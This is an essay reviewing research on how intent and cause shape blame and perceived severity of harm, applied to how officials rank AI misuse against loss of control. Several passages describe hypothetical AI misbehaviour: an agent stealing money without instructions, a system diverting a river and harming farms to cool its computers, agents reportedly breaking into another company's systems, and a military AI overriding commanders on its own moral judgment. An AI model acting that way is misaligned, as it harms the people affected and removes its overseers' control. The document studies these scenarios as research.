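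Belief mattered much more than desire. Cushman gives the example of serving a guest a cake you believe is poisoned, which is wrong even if you don't want to hurt him. This could matter a great deal for AI, because people may doubt that a machine wants anything but find it easier to accept that it had information showing that its action would cause a loss.

Cushman proposes that people assign blame through two processes. In one, they start with an action and examine the mental states behind it. In the other, they start with the damage and look for whoever caused it. This would explain an odd result from his later experiments, in which people who tried and failed to cause harm received less blame if the same harm then happened for an unrelated reason than if it didn't happen. Suppose the criminal's theft fails, and on the same night an unrelated software fault loses the money. Someone who starts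 with the missing money finds the fault, and blames the criminal less than if the money were still there.

How much an outcome affects blame depends on how bad it is. Cushman's stories involved injuries such as a burned hand or a broken ankle. Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, gave 623 people in China similar stories and also found that intention predicted blame more strongly than outcome did (weights of 0.70 and 0.26 on a common scale). In their later experiments, intention counted for less in onlookers' blame when the outcome was severe. Participants who imagined themselves as the victim gave more weight to the outcome than to the intention. If this carries over to AI, intent would affect blame least in the disasters that officials most want to prevent.

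### Harm as a side effect

In a study that Guglielmo reviews, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about the head of a company who approves a programme that will raise profits and also harm the environment. The executive says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment. Most people said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would *help* the environment and the executive was just as indifferent, most people said he did not help it intentionally.

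Knobe concluded that people's sense of right and wrong affects what they count as intentional. Guglielmo doubts this, arguing that because people expect others to prevent harm, indifference to a harm suggests that someone is fairly happy for it to happen, while indifference to a benefit doesn't suggest the same. When participants could choose other descriptions, they rarely said that the executive harmed the environment intentionally. They said that he harmed it *knowingly*, and described the version in which he helped it the same way.

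Another of Knobe's experiments suggests that people call a side effect intentional more because it breaks a rule than because it is bad. The side effect either broke a Nazi law, which was good, or complied with it, which was bad. Of the participants, 81 percent called breaking the law intentional, and only 30 percent said the same about complying.

These results bear on the AI system that ruins farms by diverting their river to cool its computers. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge harm done as a side effect less harshly than harm done as a means, mainly because it seems less intentional. Knobe's example of the executive suggests that this leniency can largely disappear if the agent knew about the damage and didn't care. A system that recorded the expected crop losses and carried on might seem very similar to him, particularly if it also broke an instruction. But people expect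 an executive to care about the damage he causes, and they may not expect that of a machine.

### Do people assume intent?

In 2008 the psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed that people treat actions as deliberate unless something persuades them otherwise. Her participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe arson or an accident. They chose the deliberate reading more often when they had to answer quickly, which would make sense if that reading came to mind first and the accidental one took more thought. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow disputed Rosset's proposal in 2012, reporting that people were no more likely to infer intent than its absence.

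The total number of deliberate readings can't show whether people assume intent, because it depends on the sentences they are given. A list about fires and punches will produce more deliberate readings than a list about spilled drinks. The effect of time pressure is more informative, but it has another possible explanation. Kupfer and colleagues report that people who are busy with another mental task can still tell whether a harm was accidental, but they condemn accidents more harshly, apparently because they give less weight to the person's innocence. Harsh judgments made in a hurry are therefore weak evidence that people assumed intent. An official reading about an AI incident between meetings might know that nobody intended the harm and still judge the company too harshly.

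Kupfer and his co-authors think people look into someone's intentions when the benefits of getting them right exceed the effort and social risk. People also use what they learn selectively. When strong political partisans in the United States learned that a wrongdoer had acted by accident or for a good reason, they reduced their blame less if he was from the other party. A government might be similarly reluctant to believe that a rival country's AI did damage by accident.

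In *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, Sweetman and McManus repeated an earlier experiment with 234 people and found that intent made slightly less difference to judgments of disgusting acts than of harmful ones.

Kupfer and colleagues argue that when evidence about intent is scarce, people pay more attention to whether someone took care, because precautions are easier to observe. An AI system's intentions are about as hard to observe as any, but safety tests leave records. There is therefore reason to expect that people will often respond to an AI's theft by asking what precautions its developer took, even if they don't firmly believe that machines lack intentions.

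### Four accounts of the same loss

The table applies the four theories to the ten million pounds that disappeared from bank accounts. Its entries are derived from the theories, not from experiments, and assume that the loss has already happened. Only the dyadic column includes a prediction about severity. The theories disagree most about the savings collapse. Dyadic morality implies that people will find a culprit, while the path model implies that they may find nobody to blame.

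| Cause of the loss | Dyadic morality | Culpable control | Path model | Cushman's two processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human attacker:** a criminal directs an AI to steal | The theft fits the template closely, so it seems very wrong and the loss seems larger. | People dislike the criminal, exaggerate his control and overlook the bank's weak security. | The theft was intentional and greed is no excuse, so blame is high. | The attempt seems very wrong even if it fails. Success adds to the blame. |
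| **Misaligned AI:** an agent steals without instructions to do so | If the AI seems able to plan, it becomes the wrongdoer and the loss seems larger. If not, people look for a human. | Blame goes to whichever of the AI, user or developer people like least. | If the theft seems intentional, people ask about the AI's reasons. If not, they ask who should and could have prevented it. | The theft seems wrong if people think the AI knew it would cause a loss. The missing money leads them to the AI or to the people behind it. |
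| **Negligent company:** managers skip the tests | The fit is weaker because nobody meant to hurt the customers, so the loss seems smaller than in a theft. | If people already dislike the company, they decide that it must have foreseen the loss. | The managers had a duty to test and could have done so, so blame can be high without intent. | Skipping the tests seems only moderately wrong if the managers expected no harm. Blame rises sharply once the money is gone. |
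| **No author:** competing agents cause a collapse | People supply a culprit, such as a bank or regulator, and the loss then seems larger. | Blame goes to the least popular firm, and people exaggerate its part in the collapse. | Blame is low unless someone, perhaps a regulator, had the duty and the ability to prevent the collapse. | No single act seems very wrong. The search for a cause spreads a little blame over many firms. |

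## Do intended disasters seem worse than accidents and natural disasters?

Ames and Fiske's volunteers judged a chief executive who cut his staff's pay and a landowner who ruined some farms. Officials mostly weigh larger hazards, such as floods, explosions and epidemics. Researchers who study these hazards make two comparisons that are easy to confuse. They compare disasters that people caused with natural disasters, and disasters that people intended with those that people caused by accident.

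The difference matters for AI because people build every AI system, so no AI disaster is natural. If people judge man-made disasters more harshly than natural ones, they should be harsher about both the criminal's theft and the savings collapse, so this would not explain why an official ranked one above the other. (A market crash can feel like a natural disaster to those caught in it, which might blur the line a little.) Evidence about intent has to come from the second comparison, between intended disasters and accidents, and there is less of that evidence.

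### Oil spills, burns and hurricanes

*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments on how people evaluate the same bad outcome when its cause differs. For example, people thought worse of an oil spill caused by humans than one caused by nature, even though both killed the same number of birds.

Siegrist and Sütterlin explain this by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by the good or bad feeling it evokes. They also gave people identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power, and people still evaluated nuclear power more negatively. Both technologies are man-made and nobody means any harm by either, so neither intent nor human involvement can explain the difference. People seem to have interpreted the new information according to how they already felt about nuclear power. Someone who already feels uneasy about AI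 might likewise read an accident report and judge the same loss to be worse if an AI agent caused it than if ordinary banking software did.

Siegrist and Sütterlin reported that people's feelings about each situation "fully mediated" their evaluations. Ames and Fiske made the same claim about the wish to blame. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because someone angry about an oil spill will probably report both a bad feeling and a wish to blame. Whichever one researchers measure may then appear to explain the whole effect.

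Another group of researchers described ten pairs of misfortunes with matching injuries to 185 people, mostly American undergraduates. One pair was an electrical burn from a nearby lightning strike and one from a fallen power line, and the researchers told people that both burns were equally severe. In nine of the ten pairs, more people thought the artificial version was more dangerous, and in seven, more people thought it was the worse event.

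The burns were an exception. More people thought the lightning was scarier and worse, but they still said they would prefer it if one of the two had to happen to them. So people can prefer a natural harm to an artificial one even when they don't think it is less bad. Researchers who asked only about preference might have mistaken a liking for nature for a judgment about severity.

The researchers also looked for signs that blame explained the preference for natural hazards. A second group of 91 people judged a perpetrator more responsible in the artificial version of nine of the ten pairs. But across the pairs, the difference in responsibility was only weakly correlated with how strongly people preferred the natural version (0.17). Ten pairs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but these results don't support the idea that people dislike artificial hazards because someone is to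 blame.

*The climate change beliefs fallacy* (2020), from Siegrist's research group, compared judgments of the 2017 hurricanes by people who believe that human activity causes climate change and people who believe that natural processes do. Those who held humans responsible thought that the same storms had worse consequences and had caused more suffering. The researchers call this a fallacy because the suffering depended on the damage, not on what caused the storms.

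It may well be a fallacy, but the researchers could not assign people their beliefs. People who accept that humans are changing the climate may have followed the news about the storms more closely, or may already have been more worried about hurricanes. Seeing the destruction may also have persuaded some people that humans were responsible. An experiment that told people different things about the cause of one storm would help to settle this.

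Together, these studies make it fairly likely that harm seems worse when people cause it, but they provide very little evidence about intent. People who burn petrol don't intend to cause hurricanes, and the study that matched injuries grouped careless and deliberate perpetrators together.

### An explosion at a theme park

A survey by risk-perception researchers William Burns and Paul Slovic comes closer to comparing intended disasters with accidental ones. The University of Oregon dates it to 2004. Rosoff and John (2009) report in *Risk Perception* that 121 business undergraduates each read 16 scenarios about something going wrong at a theme park.

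Slovic (2016), in *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights*, reproduces two of the scenarios. In one, a suicidal terrorist sets off a bomb near a crowd of tourists and kills at least 495 of them. In the other, a terrorist releases anthrax near a group of government officials, but nobody has died. Other scenarios described explosions and disease outbreaks that did not involve terrorists, such as a propane tank accident. Burns and Slovic varied the number of deaths (0, 15 or 495) independently of the cause, so they could compare terrorism with other events that killed as many people.

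The students said they would feel more at risk after terrorism than after the other events, less able to protect themselves, and more inclined to avoid public places. They had less trust in police and firefighters to reduce the danger quickly, but more trust in government officials. Anthrax made them feel more at risk than a bomb did, even though terrorists had caused both intentionally.

Terrorism differs from an accident in more than intent. The survey can show how much the other differences matter, because half of the events without terrorists were crimes and half were unintentional. If intent added one point to the ratings and nothing else about terrorism had any effect, a crime would score one point above an accident. Terrorism would score only half a point above the average of the other events, since half of those were intentional too. Whether the terrorists wanted to free prisoners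 or spread fear would make no difference, because the act is intentional either way. Averaged over the whole survey, the effect of motive would therefore be half a point, the same as the effect of terrorism.

In Burns and Slovic's chapter *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike*, students' answers to a survey depended most on whether the event was terrorism and whether it was an explosion or a disease. Whether it involved suicide or negligence came next, followed by motive and the type of victim, so something about terrorism besides intent evidently bothered the students.

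In Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009), Burns suggests that terrorism differs from other disasters partly in its malevolence, but also because it has no natural end at which anyone can sound the "all clear". The danger from a propane fire is over once firefighters have put it out, but after a bombing, the people behind it may be planning another.

The wording of the question makes this explanation more plausible. The survey asked students to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they would "feel at risk after learning of this event", which is mostly a question about what might happen next. A student could think that a propane explosion and a bomb were equally terrible for the people they killed, and still reasonably give the bomb a higher score. Rosoff and John also describe a national survey of 1,000 people in which perceived risk followed people's estimates of likelihood more closely than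 their estimates of deaths, both for terrorism and for other events. The theme-park results therefore don't show that intended disasters seem more *severe*.

The number of deaths made little difference to the students' answers once Burns and Slovic had allowed for the other factors. The design probably exaggerated how little the students cared whether an explosion killed nobody or 495 people. Each student was in one of six groups of about 20 and saw the same death toll in all 16 scenarios, so they had no other toll to compare it with. But every student read about both terrorism and accidents, which made that difference easy to notice.

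Burns and Slovic (2008), in *The Diffusion of Fear*, later used a computer simulation to model how a city of a million adults would react to an anthrax attack, a bomb and a propane accident that each killed 500 people. Two months later, 44% of the simulated public were still fearful after the anthrax, 24% after the bomb and 20% after the propane. But Burns and Slovic had given the events different "risk signals" of 1 for anthrax, 0.8 for the bomb and 0.3 for propane, based partly on the survey and partly on conversations with emergency workers. They also judged that investigations would last 60, 30 and 10 days respectively. Because the model assumed from the start that terrorism is more alarming, its results aren't independent evidence that it is.

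### Are terrorism deaths worth more to prevent?

A 2009 survey by the economist W. Kip Viscusi seems to give the most direct support for an intent premium. Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities* summarises the survey, which used a nationally representative sample of Americans. On average, respondents valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as much as preventing a natural disaster death, but about as much as preventing a traffic death.

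Viscusi compared terrorism deaths with natural-disaster deaths by measuring both against traffic deaths. In one series of choices, people traded traffic deaths against terrorism deaths, and in another, against deaths in natural disasters. Suppose someone considers it equally good to prevent 100 traffic deaths, 100 terrorism deaths or 200 disaster deaths (round figures to show the method, not Viscusi's results). For that person, preventing one terrorism death is worth as much as preventing one traffic death, and preventing one disaster death is worth half as much.

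People valued traffic deaths as highly as terrorism deaths, and valued natural disaster deaths less. The traffic deaths make it much harder to believe that intent explains the gap between terrorism and natural disasters, because very few drivers who kill someone mean to do it. If intent made the difference, people should have valued traffic deaths about the same as disaster deaths, and terrorism deaths well above both.

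That pattern fits the difference between human and natural causes better than the one between intended and accidental causes. People cause both car crashes and terrorist attacks, and nobody causes an earthquake. But Viscusi has other explanations, some unrelated to who caused the deaths. He thinks people are less sympathetic to victims of natural disasters who seem to have accepted the danger, for example because they expected insurance to cover their losses. If so, blame does affect the results, but people are blaming the victims, which makes their deaths seem less urgent to prevent. He also mentions that terrorism creates dread and that individuals can't control their exposure to it.

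Someone who still believes in an intent premium could reply that traffic deaths scored highly out of self-interest, because nearly everyone travels by road and could die there. Terrorism is a much smaller danger to most people, so its high score must have another cause, which could be intent. The first half of this argument has some support. Viscusi found that people who had lived through a hurricane valued preventing disaster deaths more than others did, by more than a third in one version of his analysis, so experience of a danger does seem to matter. And even people at little risk from terrorism valued preventing terrorism deaths much more than preventing disaster deaths.

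This reply could be right, but only if two unrelated causes raised the value people place on preventing traffic deaths and terrorism deaths to about the same level. It also doesn't show that the extra value for terrorism deaths comes from intent rather than dread or lack of control. A better test would compare terrorism with an accidental explosion that was just as rare and sudden. Until someone does that, Viscusi's survey is compatible with a sizeable intent premium, a small one or none.

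Viscusi also asked people which deaths they would rather prevent, not how severe they thought the deaths were, and a person can prefer to prevent one kind of death without thinking it a worse way to die. This makes his survey more relevant to policy priority than the experiments on perceived severity, though it measured the public's priorities rather than officials'. Vanderbilt Law School reports Viscusi's view that the premium on terrorism is consistent with the Department of Homeland Security's greater emphasis on terrorism than on natural disasters. But if the department only followed the public's valuations, it would have no reason to put a terrorism death ahead of a road death.

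*Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) considered how American regulators should value deaths from terrorism. Regulators use the value per statistical life, which adds up what many people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $650 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $6.5 million to prevent one expected death. This figure is roughly the average of the best estimates Robinson and colleagues had.

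They suggest that the value might be as much as double for terrorism, because people may dread it more and find it more ambiguous and harder to control or avoid than the workplace dangers from which many of the estimates come. An accidental laboratory leak could have all of these features, and so could an AI system that its developer had lost control of. Regulators who raised the value for these reasons would therefore have to raise it for some accidents as well.

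### Climate change and the missing villain

If intent makes people take a danger seriously, a very large danger that nobody intends is likely to get less attention than it deserves. Climate change is the usual example. The psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff argued in 2012 that it fails to provoke a strong moral reaction, partly because nobody set out to do harm.

The argument is plausible, but it is a conjecture about why people respond weakly to climate change. The weak response alone can't confirm it, because climate change differs from a terrorist attack in many ways besides intent. It is slow, many of its victims live far away or have not been born, and reducing it costs money now. Nearly everyone in a rich country contributes to it, so people may be uncomfortable looking for a culprit. Any of these differences could reduce concern even if intent had no effect.

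In the hurricane study, people who thought that humans were changing the climate judged the storm damage to be worse, although presumably hardly any of them believed that someone had planned it. If their beliefs caused that difference, human responsibility can make a harm seem more severe even when nobody intended it.

The 2008 financial crisis fits poorly with the idea that people neglect dangers without a villain. A few months after the crash, Burns wrote in Cato Unbound that many Americans were afraid and angry about the economy and, for the moment, were not focused on terrorism. Many people blamed bankers for the crisis, but nobody had attacked the banks, and the bankers had not meant to ruin them.

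Fear about the crisis also lasted about as long as fear after some attacks. *Public Response* (Burns, 2009) gives half-lives for several reactions, meaning the time it took for half of the effect to disappear. The half-life was 45 days for the fall in train passengers after the 2005 London bombings, and about 90 days for the fall in US domestic air travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For a stock-market index that tracks investors' fear, it was 65 days after the crisis began. The order of these figures means little, because commuters have less choice about travelling than investors have about holding shares. But the figures do make it hard to claim that only an attack can keep people frightened for months.

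The crisis and climate change both arose from many people's decisions, and nobody intended the damage in either case. The most obvious difference is speed, since people lost their homes and savings within months of the crash. A direct test of Markowitz and Shariff's idea would hold the speed and the damage constant and change only the cause. Some people would read that a company had flooded a town deliberately, others that it had done so through carelessness, and others that thousands of households had each contributed a little to the flood. If concern about climate change is weaker because there is no villain, the third group should be less concerned than the first.

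## Do officials judge intended harm as the public does?

Suppose a minister spends more on stopping terrorists from misusing AI than on preventing an equally likely and equally deadly accident. She might sincerely believe that the attack would be worse, in which case she shares the bias that Ames and Fiske found in their volunteers. Or she might think the two are equally bad, but want to keep her job and expect voters to be angrier with her if she failed to stop the attack.

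These explanations involve blame for different people. Ames and Fiske's readers blamed the landowner who ruined the farms, but a minister worried about her job fears being blamed for failing to prevent the harm. The explanations also predict different behaviour in private. A minister who thinks the attack is worse will rank it first even in an anonymous survey, while one who only fears the voters has less reason to.

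### Politicians and judges in experiments

In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges were among the participants who gave deliberate actions higher harm ratings. This is the most direct evidence of how officials react to intent. But judges consider one past case at a time, and don't have to decide whether it matters more than a future risk such as a flood.

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) gave professional judges stories like Knobe's, about a side effect that someone foresaw. Like the public, the judges were more likely to call the side effect intentional when it was bad, and more so the worse it was. Here severity influences judgments of intent, which is the reverse of harm magnification. If other officials do the same, a large enough AI accident could look deliberate to them.

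The evidence on politicians is less direct. Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision-making tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found them at least as prone as other people to several well-known errors, such as sticking with a failing plan because they had already invested in it. Kertzer (2022) pooled experiments run on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two. So it would be surprising if politicians were immune to harm magnification. But sticking with a failing plan has little to do with anger at a wrongdoer, and people can easily be prone to one without the other.

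Another approach is to ask ordinary people to imagine holding office. Böhm and Pfister (2017), in *The perceiver's social role and a risk's causal structure*, had 270 people evaluate environmental risks from the viewpoint of a mayor, an expecting parent or an environmental activist. People found risks with human causes more blameworthy than those with natural causes and felt more outrage about them. Their role made less difference than the cause did.

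Pretending to be a mayor evidently did little to weaken people's moral reactions. But a pretend mayor has no voters, lawyers or budget, so the experiment can't show what a real mayor would do. It also compared human causes with natural ones, not intended harm with accidents. The cause of a risk substantially affected people's moral evaluations, but had less effect on their evaluations of its consequences. This counts slightly against harm magnification, because if blame made damage seem much larger, the cause should have substantially affected both.

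### Blame for failing to stop an attack

The best-known evidence on the minister's other motive, fear of blame, comes from McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther's *A policy maker's dilemma* (2011). They first asked 60 students how the US Department of Homeland Security should divide its budget for preventing terrorism. Just over half said it should balance how likely each attack was against how bad its consequences would be. Only 1% said it should focus on the attacks the public would blame it for most, and none said it should focus on the most upsetting ones.

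In Study 1, 111 students at Princeton rated how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent attacks on six American landmarks, including the Empire State Building and the Golden Gate Bridge. In these hypothetical attacks, terrorists used a hijacked plane, a truck full of explosives or a rocket launcher. At the end of an hour of unrelated questionnaires, they also rated how likely a terrorist organisation was to attempt each kind of attack.

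| Means of attack | Blame for the government (0 to 6) | Likelihood (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked plane | 3.50 | 3.69 |
| Rocket launcher | 3.04 | 3.35 |
| Truck full of explosives | 2.90 | 4.70 |

The students thought the truck attack was the most likely of the three, but blamed the government least for failing to stop it. How likely a student thought an attack was had almost no relation to how much they blamed the government, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.09. Half the students read that each attack would kill about 50 people, and the other half read about 300. The death toll made no difference to their answers, perhaps because each student saw only one, as in the theme-park survey.

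McGraw and colleagues think the plane attracted more blame because it was more upsetting. A more charitable explanation is that people blame officials for failing at something they had the duty and the means to do, as the path model predicts. The American government screens every airline passenger, but nobody searches every truck that crosses the Brooklyn Bridge, so people who judge this way would blame officials more for the plane.

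McGraw and colleagues later asked people how easy various attacks would be to prevent, and found no relationship between ease and blame. This doesn't rule out the charitable explanation, because the average ratings of ease barely varied, all falling between 3.4 and 4.4 on a seven-point scale, and the list did not include a hijacked airliner.

The participants in Study 2 were members of the Decision Analysis Society, who should have been hard to mislead because many of them weigh consequences against probabilities for a living. Of the 293 who finished the survey, some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 terrorist attacks, and the others rated how likely each attack was. Everyone then rated how much priority each attack should get in the budget. The average correlation with budget priority was 0.63 for blame and 0.23 for likelihood. Among analysts with a doctorate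 and at least ten years' experience, the figures were 0.73 and 0.20.

The analysts' neglect of likelihood looks like a serious lapse by the profession, but it was not total. When McGraw and colleagues compared the average ratings of the 14 attacks, blame alone accounted for 64.4% of the variation in budget priority, and adding likelihood raised this to 80.1%.

Study 3 helps to explain the role of blame. It used 12 attacks from the government's planning scenarios, ranging from a cyberattack on the financial system to a nuclear bomb in a large city. Each of five groups of about 23 adults made only one kind of judgment, so nobody could make their answers to different questions match. Attacks that scored higher on blame tended to score higher on budget priority (a correlation of 0.79), and severity was even more strongly correlated with budget priority (0.94).

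When McGraw and colleagues controlled separately for severity, number of casualties, and how upsetting people found the attack, the correlation between blame and budget priority fell below 0.36 each time. With only 12 attacks, a correlation that small can't be distinguished from chance. The simplest interpretation is that people wanted to spend most on the worst attacks and would also blame the government most for those. They need not have thought about blame when they set the budget.

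In Study 4, McGraw and colleagues tried to make people pay attention to likelihood. They showed half of the 180 participants a ranking of the 12 attacks from most to least likely. They told these participants that the ranking came from terrorism experts, though it actually came from 20 people much like the participants. Those who saw the ranking gave likelier attacks higher budget priority, with a correlation of 0.67, while the other participants' priorities had no relationship with likelihood. The ranking made no difference to how much people would blame the government after an attack.

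Each group had only about 18 people, so both results are shaky. The change in the budgets was statistically significant only on a test that looked for an effect in one direction. Blame did not change, but a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

If the results are right, officials face a dilemma between protecting the public and avoiding blame. For example, using invented figures, one kind of attack might injure 10,000 people and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year, while another might injure 500 people and have a 1 in 10 chance. The expected number of injuries is 10 for the first and 50 for the second, so an official who wants to protect the public should worry more about the second. One who wants to avoid blame may prefer to prevent the first, because if it happens, people will care little that it was unlikely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001,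 President Bush and his national security adviser said that nobody could have predicted them. McGraw and colleagues doubt that this defence works. They suggest giving some officials fixed or lifelong appointments, as judges have, so that they can act on the probabilities without fear of losing their jobs.

None of the participants was an official acting in that role, and McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that they did not survey policymakers or analyse real decisions about terrorism. They infer the dilemma from how the public judges officials and from other research showing that politicians respond to public opinion. That inference seems reasonable, but it does not show how much of any real budget is due to fear of blame.

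### Would an accident bring less blame?

Terrorists carried out every attack in these studies. Because intent never varied, the studies can't show whether officials would get less blame for an accident of the same size. There are good reasons to doubt that they would, and so to doubt that fear of blame leads officials to prioritise misuse over other AI dangers.

A terrorist gives the public someone else to blame, as the driver who ignored a stop sign did for Alicke's students. A minister who fails to prevent an AI-assisted attack can blame the attacker, and people may rally behind her. If several firms' AI agents cause a bank to collapse, there is no attacker, and the regulator who approved the agents may be the easiest person to blame. A careful regulator might therefore worry most about the savings market.

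The opposite is also possible, since people may regard protection from attack as the government's first duty and may be content to blame a company for an accident. Which is closer to the truth probably depends on the country, the kind of accident, and whether officials had received a warning.

McGraw and colleagues' results suggest that people who fear blame give priority to severe and upsetting dangers over likely ones. A catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI would be both severe and upsetting, so officials trying to avoid blame might give it more attention than its likelihood justified, whether or not anyone would regard the AI as a culprit. They could still neglect it if they expected it to happen after they had left office, but the same is true of a terrorist attack.

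### How officials rank the dangers of AI

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security specialists about both misuse and loss of control for *AI and the Future of National Security*, published in September 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in government. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, according to Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

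The survey asked respondents for their top three threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was chosen by 72%, and automated disinformation by 51%. Security weaknesses in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI were each chosen by 39%.

The order is what one would expect if intent made a danger seem worse. The answers were confidential, so fear of voters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But people rank threats by how bad they think each one is, how likely they think it is and how far they regard it as their job, so misuse might come first for several ordinary reasons other than intent.

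One explanation is that the question was about national security, and people in that field spend their careers thinking about adversaries. Mauro reports that a biosecurity specialist at the survey's launch was surprised by how much respondents agreed that AI increases the risk of biological weapons. She had found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. About 70% of those who answered said that AI already increased the risk meaningfully or would do so within three years, though only 25 people took that part of the survey.

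An official who thinks loss of control is unlikely also has a good reason to put misuse first, however bad she thinks loss of control would be. Bengio and colleagues note that experts differ greatly over how likely loss of control is, and that some find catastrophic versions of it implausible. The specialists' median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%.

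The wording and order of the options may also have affected the answers. "Humans gradually ceding agency" describes people slowly giving up control over decisions, which is closer to a structural risk than to an AI that steals or attacks in pursuit of its own goal. The misuse option came with vivid examples of weapons. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

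Some of the written comments bear more directly on the question of culprits. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that some respondents thought loss of control relatively improbable, or argued that people can still manage systems that have no volition. Respondents who made the second argument were treating the AI as equipment. Other respondents placed loss of control among the most serious and underrated risks.

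The strongest evidence against intent as the main explanation comes from other parts of the same survey. When 42 of the specialists ranked the risks that AI poses to nuclear weapons systems, their most common top-three choices were mistaken or ambiguous recommendations from AI and people's tendency to trust machines too much under time pressure, each chosen by 62%. In written answers, they feared accidental nuclear war more than a deliberate strike. When all the specialists ranked the risks of using AI in the armed forces, the most common top-three choice, also at 62%, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could manage.

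Nobody intends either of these harms. If officials consistently downgraded dangers without a culprit, we would not expect accidental nuclear war to have ranked above a deliberate attack. A better explanation may be that the specialists think about the most plausible route to disaster in each field. With biological weapons, that is someone who wants to kill people, and with nuclear weapons, it is a false alarm. Intent may still affect their judgments. It might have raised the figure for misuse from, say, 60% to 72%, a difference the survey could not have detected.

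Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, and 111 of the 350 they invited took part. They warn that the sample probably contains too many people who already regard AI as an important policy issue. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says she is sure that the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September, members of both parties in Congress were proposing AI policies amid growing concern about developers losing control of their models.

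Surveys of elected politicians and their staff have mostly covered questions other than intent. Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states to study whether AI policy was becoming partisan. In a poll reported in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), 40 Ohio legislators answered questions about their own use of AI and how to regulate it. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the congressional aides surveyed wanted a combination of federal and state rules. A legislator's answer about who should regulate AI doesn't show whether they worry more about terrorists or about runaway machines.

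*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, cites only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. The 690 local officials in that study answered questions mainly about whether to adopt technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

Politicians' discussions with one another give some idea of the range of their worries about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a discussion in the House of Representatives that April. One member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive government data to chatbots, which would be carelessness. Another asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to use someone's likeness in pornographic images, which is misuse. A third worried that a military AI might stop American forces from taking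 lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion. This is a fear of misalignment, though the AI would be refusing to do harm. Three remarks can't show which danger Congress takes most seriously, but at least one member could imagine an AI having a will of its own.

An experiment could separate the minister's two possible motives. Researchers would describe the same ten-million-pound loss, with the same chance of happening again, to several hundred serving officials, and vary only whether a criminal, an AI agent, a careless company or a crowded market had caused it. Each official would rate how bad the loss was and decide how much to spend on preventing another. Half would answer anonymously, and the other half would know that a newspaper was going to publish their names and decisions. If even the anonymous officials spent more when a criminal caused the loss, and also rated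 that loss as worse, they would share the public's judgment. If only the named officials spent more, they would be worrying about the public's reaction.

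## Do people see intentions and guilt in an AI?

Some of the national security specialists in the 2026 survey thought people could manage AI systems because the systems have no will of their own. If most people agree that AI systems have no will, they shouldn't see the agent that stole ten million pounds without being asked as a culprit, and its theft should seem no worse to them than losing the same amount to a software fault.

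Psychologists study this question as mind perception, which is how much people credit something with agency (planning and choosing) and experience (feeling). In an early survey, Gray, Gray and Wegner asked people about 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. Respondents rated the robot as having more agency than a young chimpanzee and less than a five-year-old child, but only about as much experience as a dead person.

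Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) updated the comparison in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* with 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human. Each of 975 Americans saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 of these and rated each one from 0 to 100.

| | Agency | Experience | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 94 | 97 | 94 |
| Highest-rated AI | 39 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 17 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 55 (Tesla's self-driving car) |
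| Lowest-rated AI | 22 (Jennie) | 5 (Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner) | 23 (Roomba) |
| Lowest-rated object | 4 (rock) | 4 (plate) | 9 (plate) |

Moral agency is the closest of the three to guilt. It averages people's ratings of how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. The Tesla scored about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT about the same as a cat. Every AI system scored far below a corporation.

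Cicero is the most instructive case for misalignment. Participants read that it could use deceptive strategies, and they rated its agency higher than any other AI's, but they rated its moral agency higher than that of only two others. Perhaps they excused it because lying is part of the game Diplomacy. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people also consider how much harm a system could do, and a car, for example, can kill someone. Either way, people can think that a machine plans and deceives without thinking it especially guilty.

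The agency and experience people attributed to the AI systems together explained only about 11% of the variation in how much moral agency they attributed to them, and each mattered about equally. The role of experience counts against the idea that people see AI as a culprit, because they think these systems feel almost nothing.

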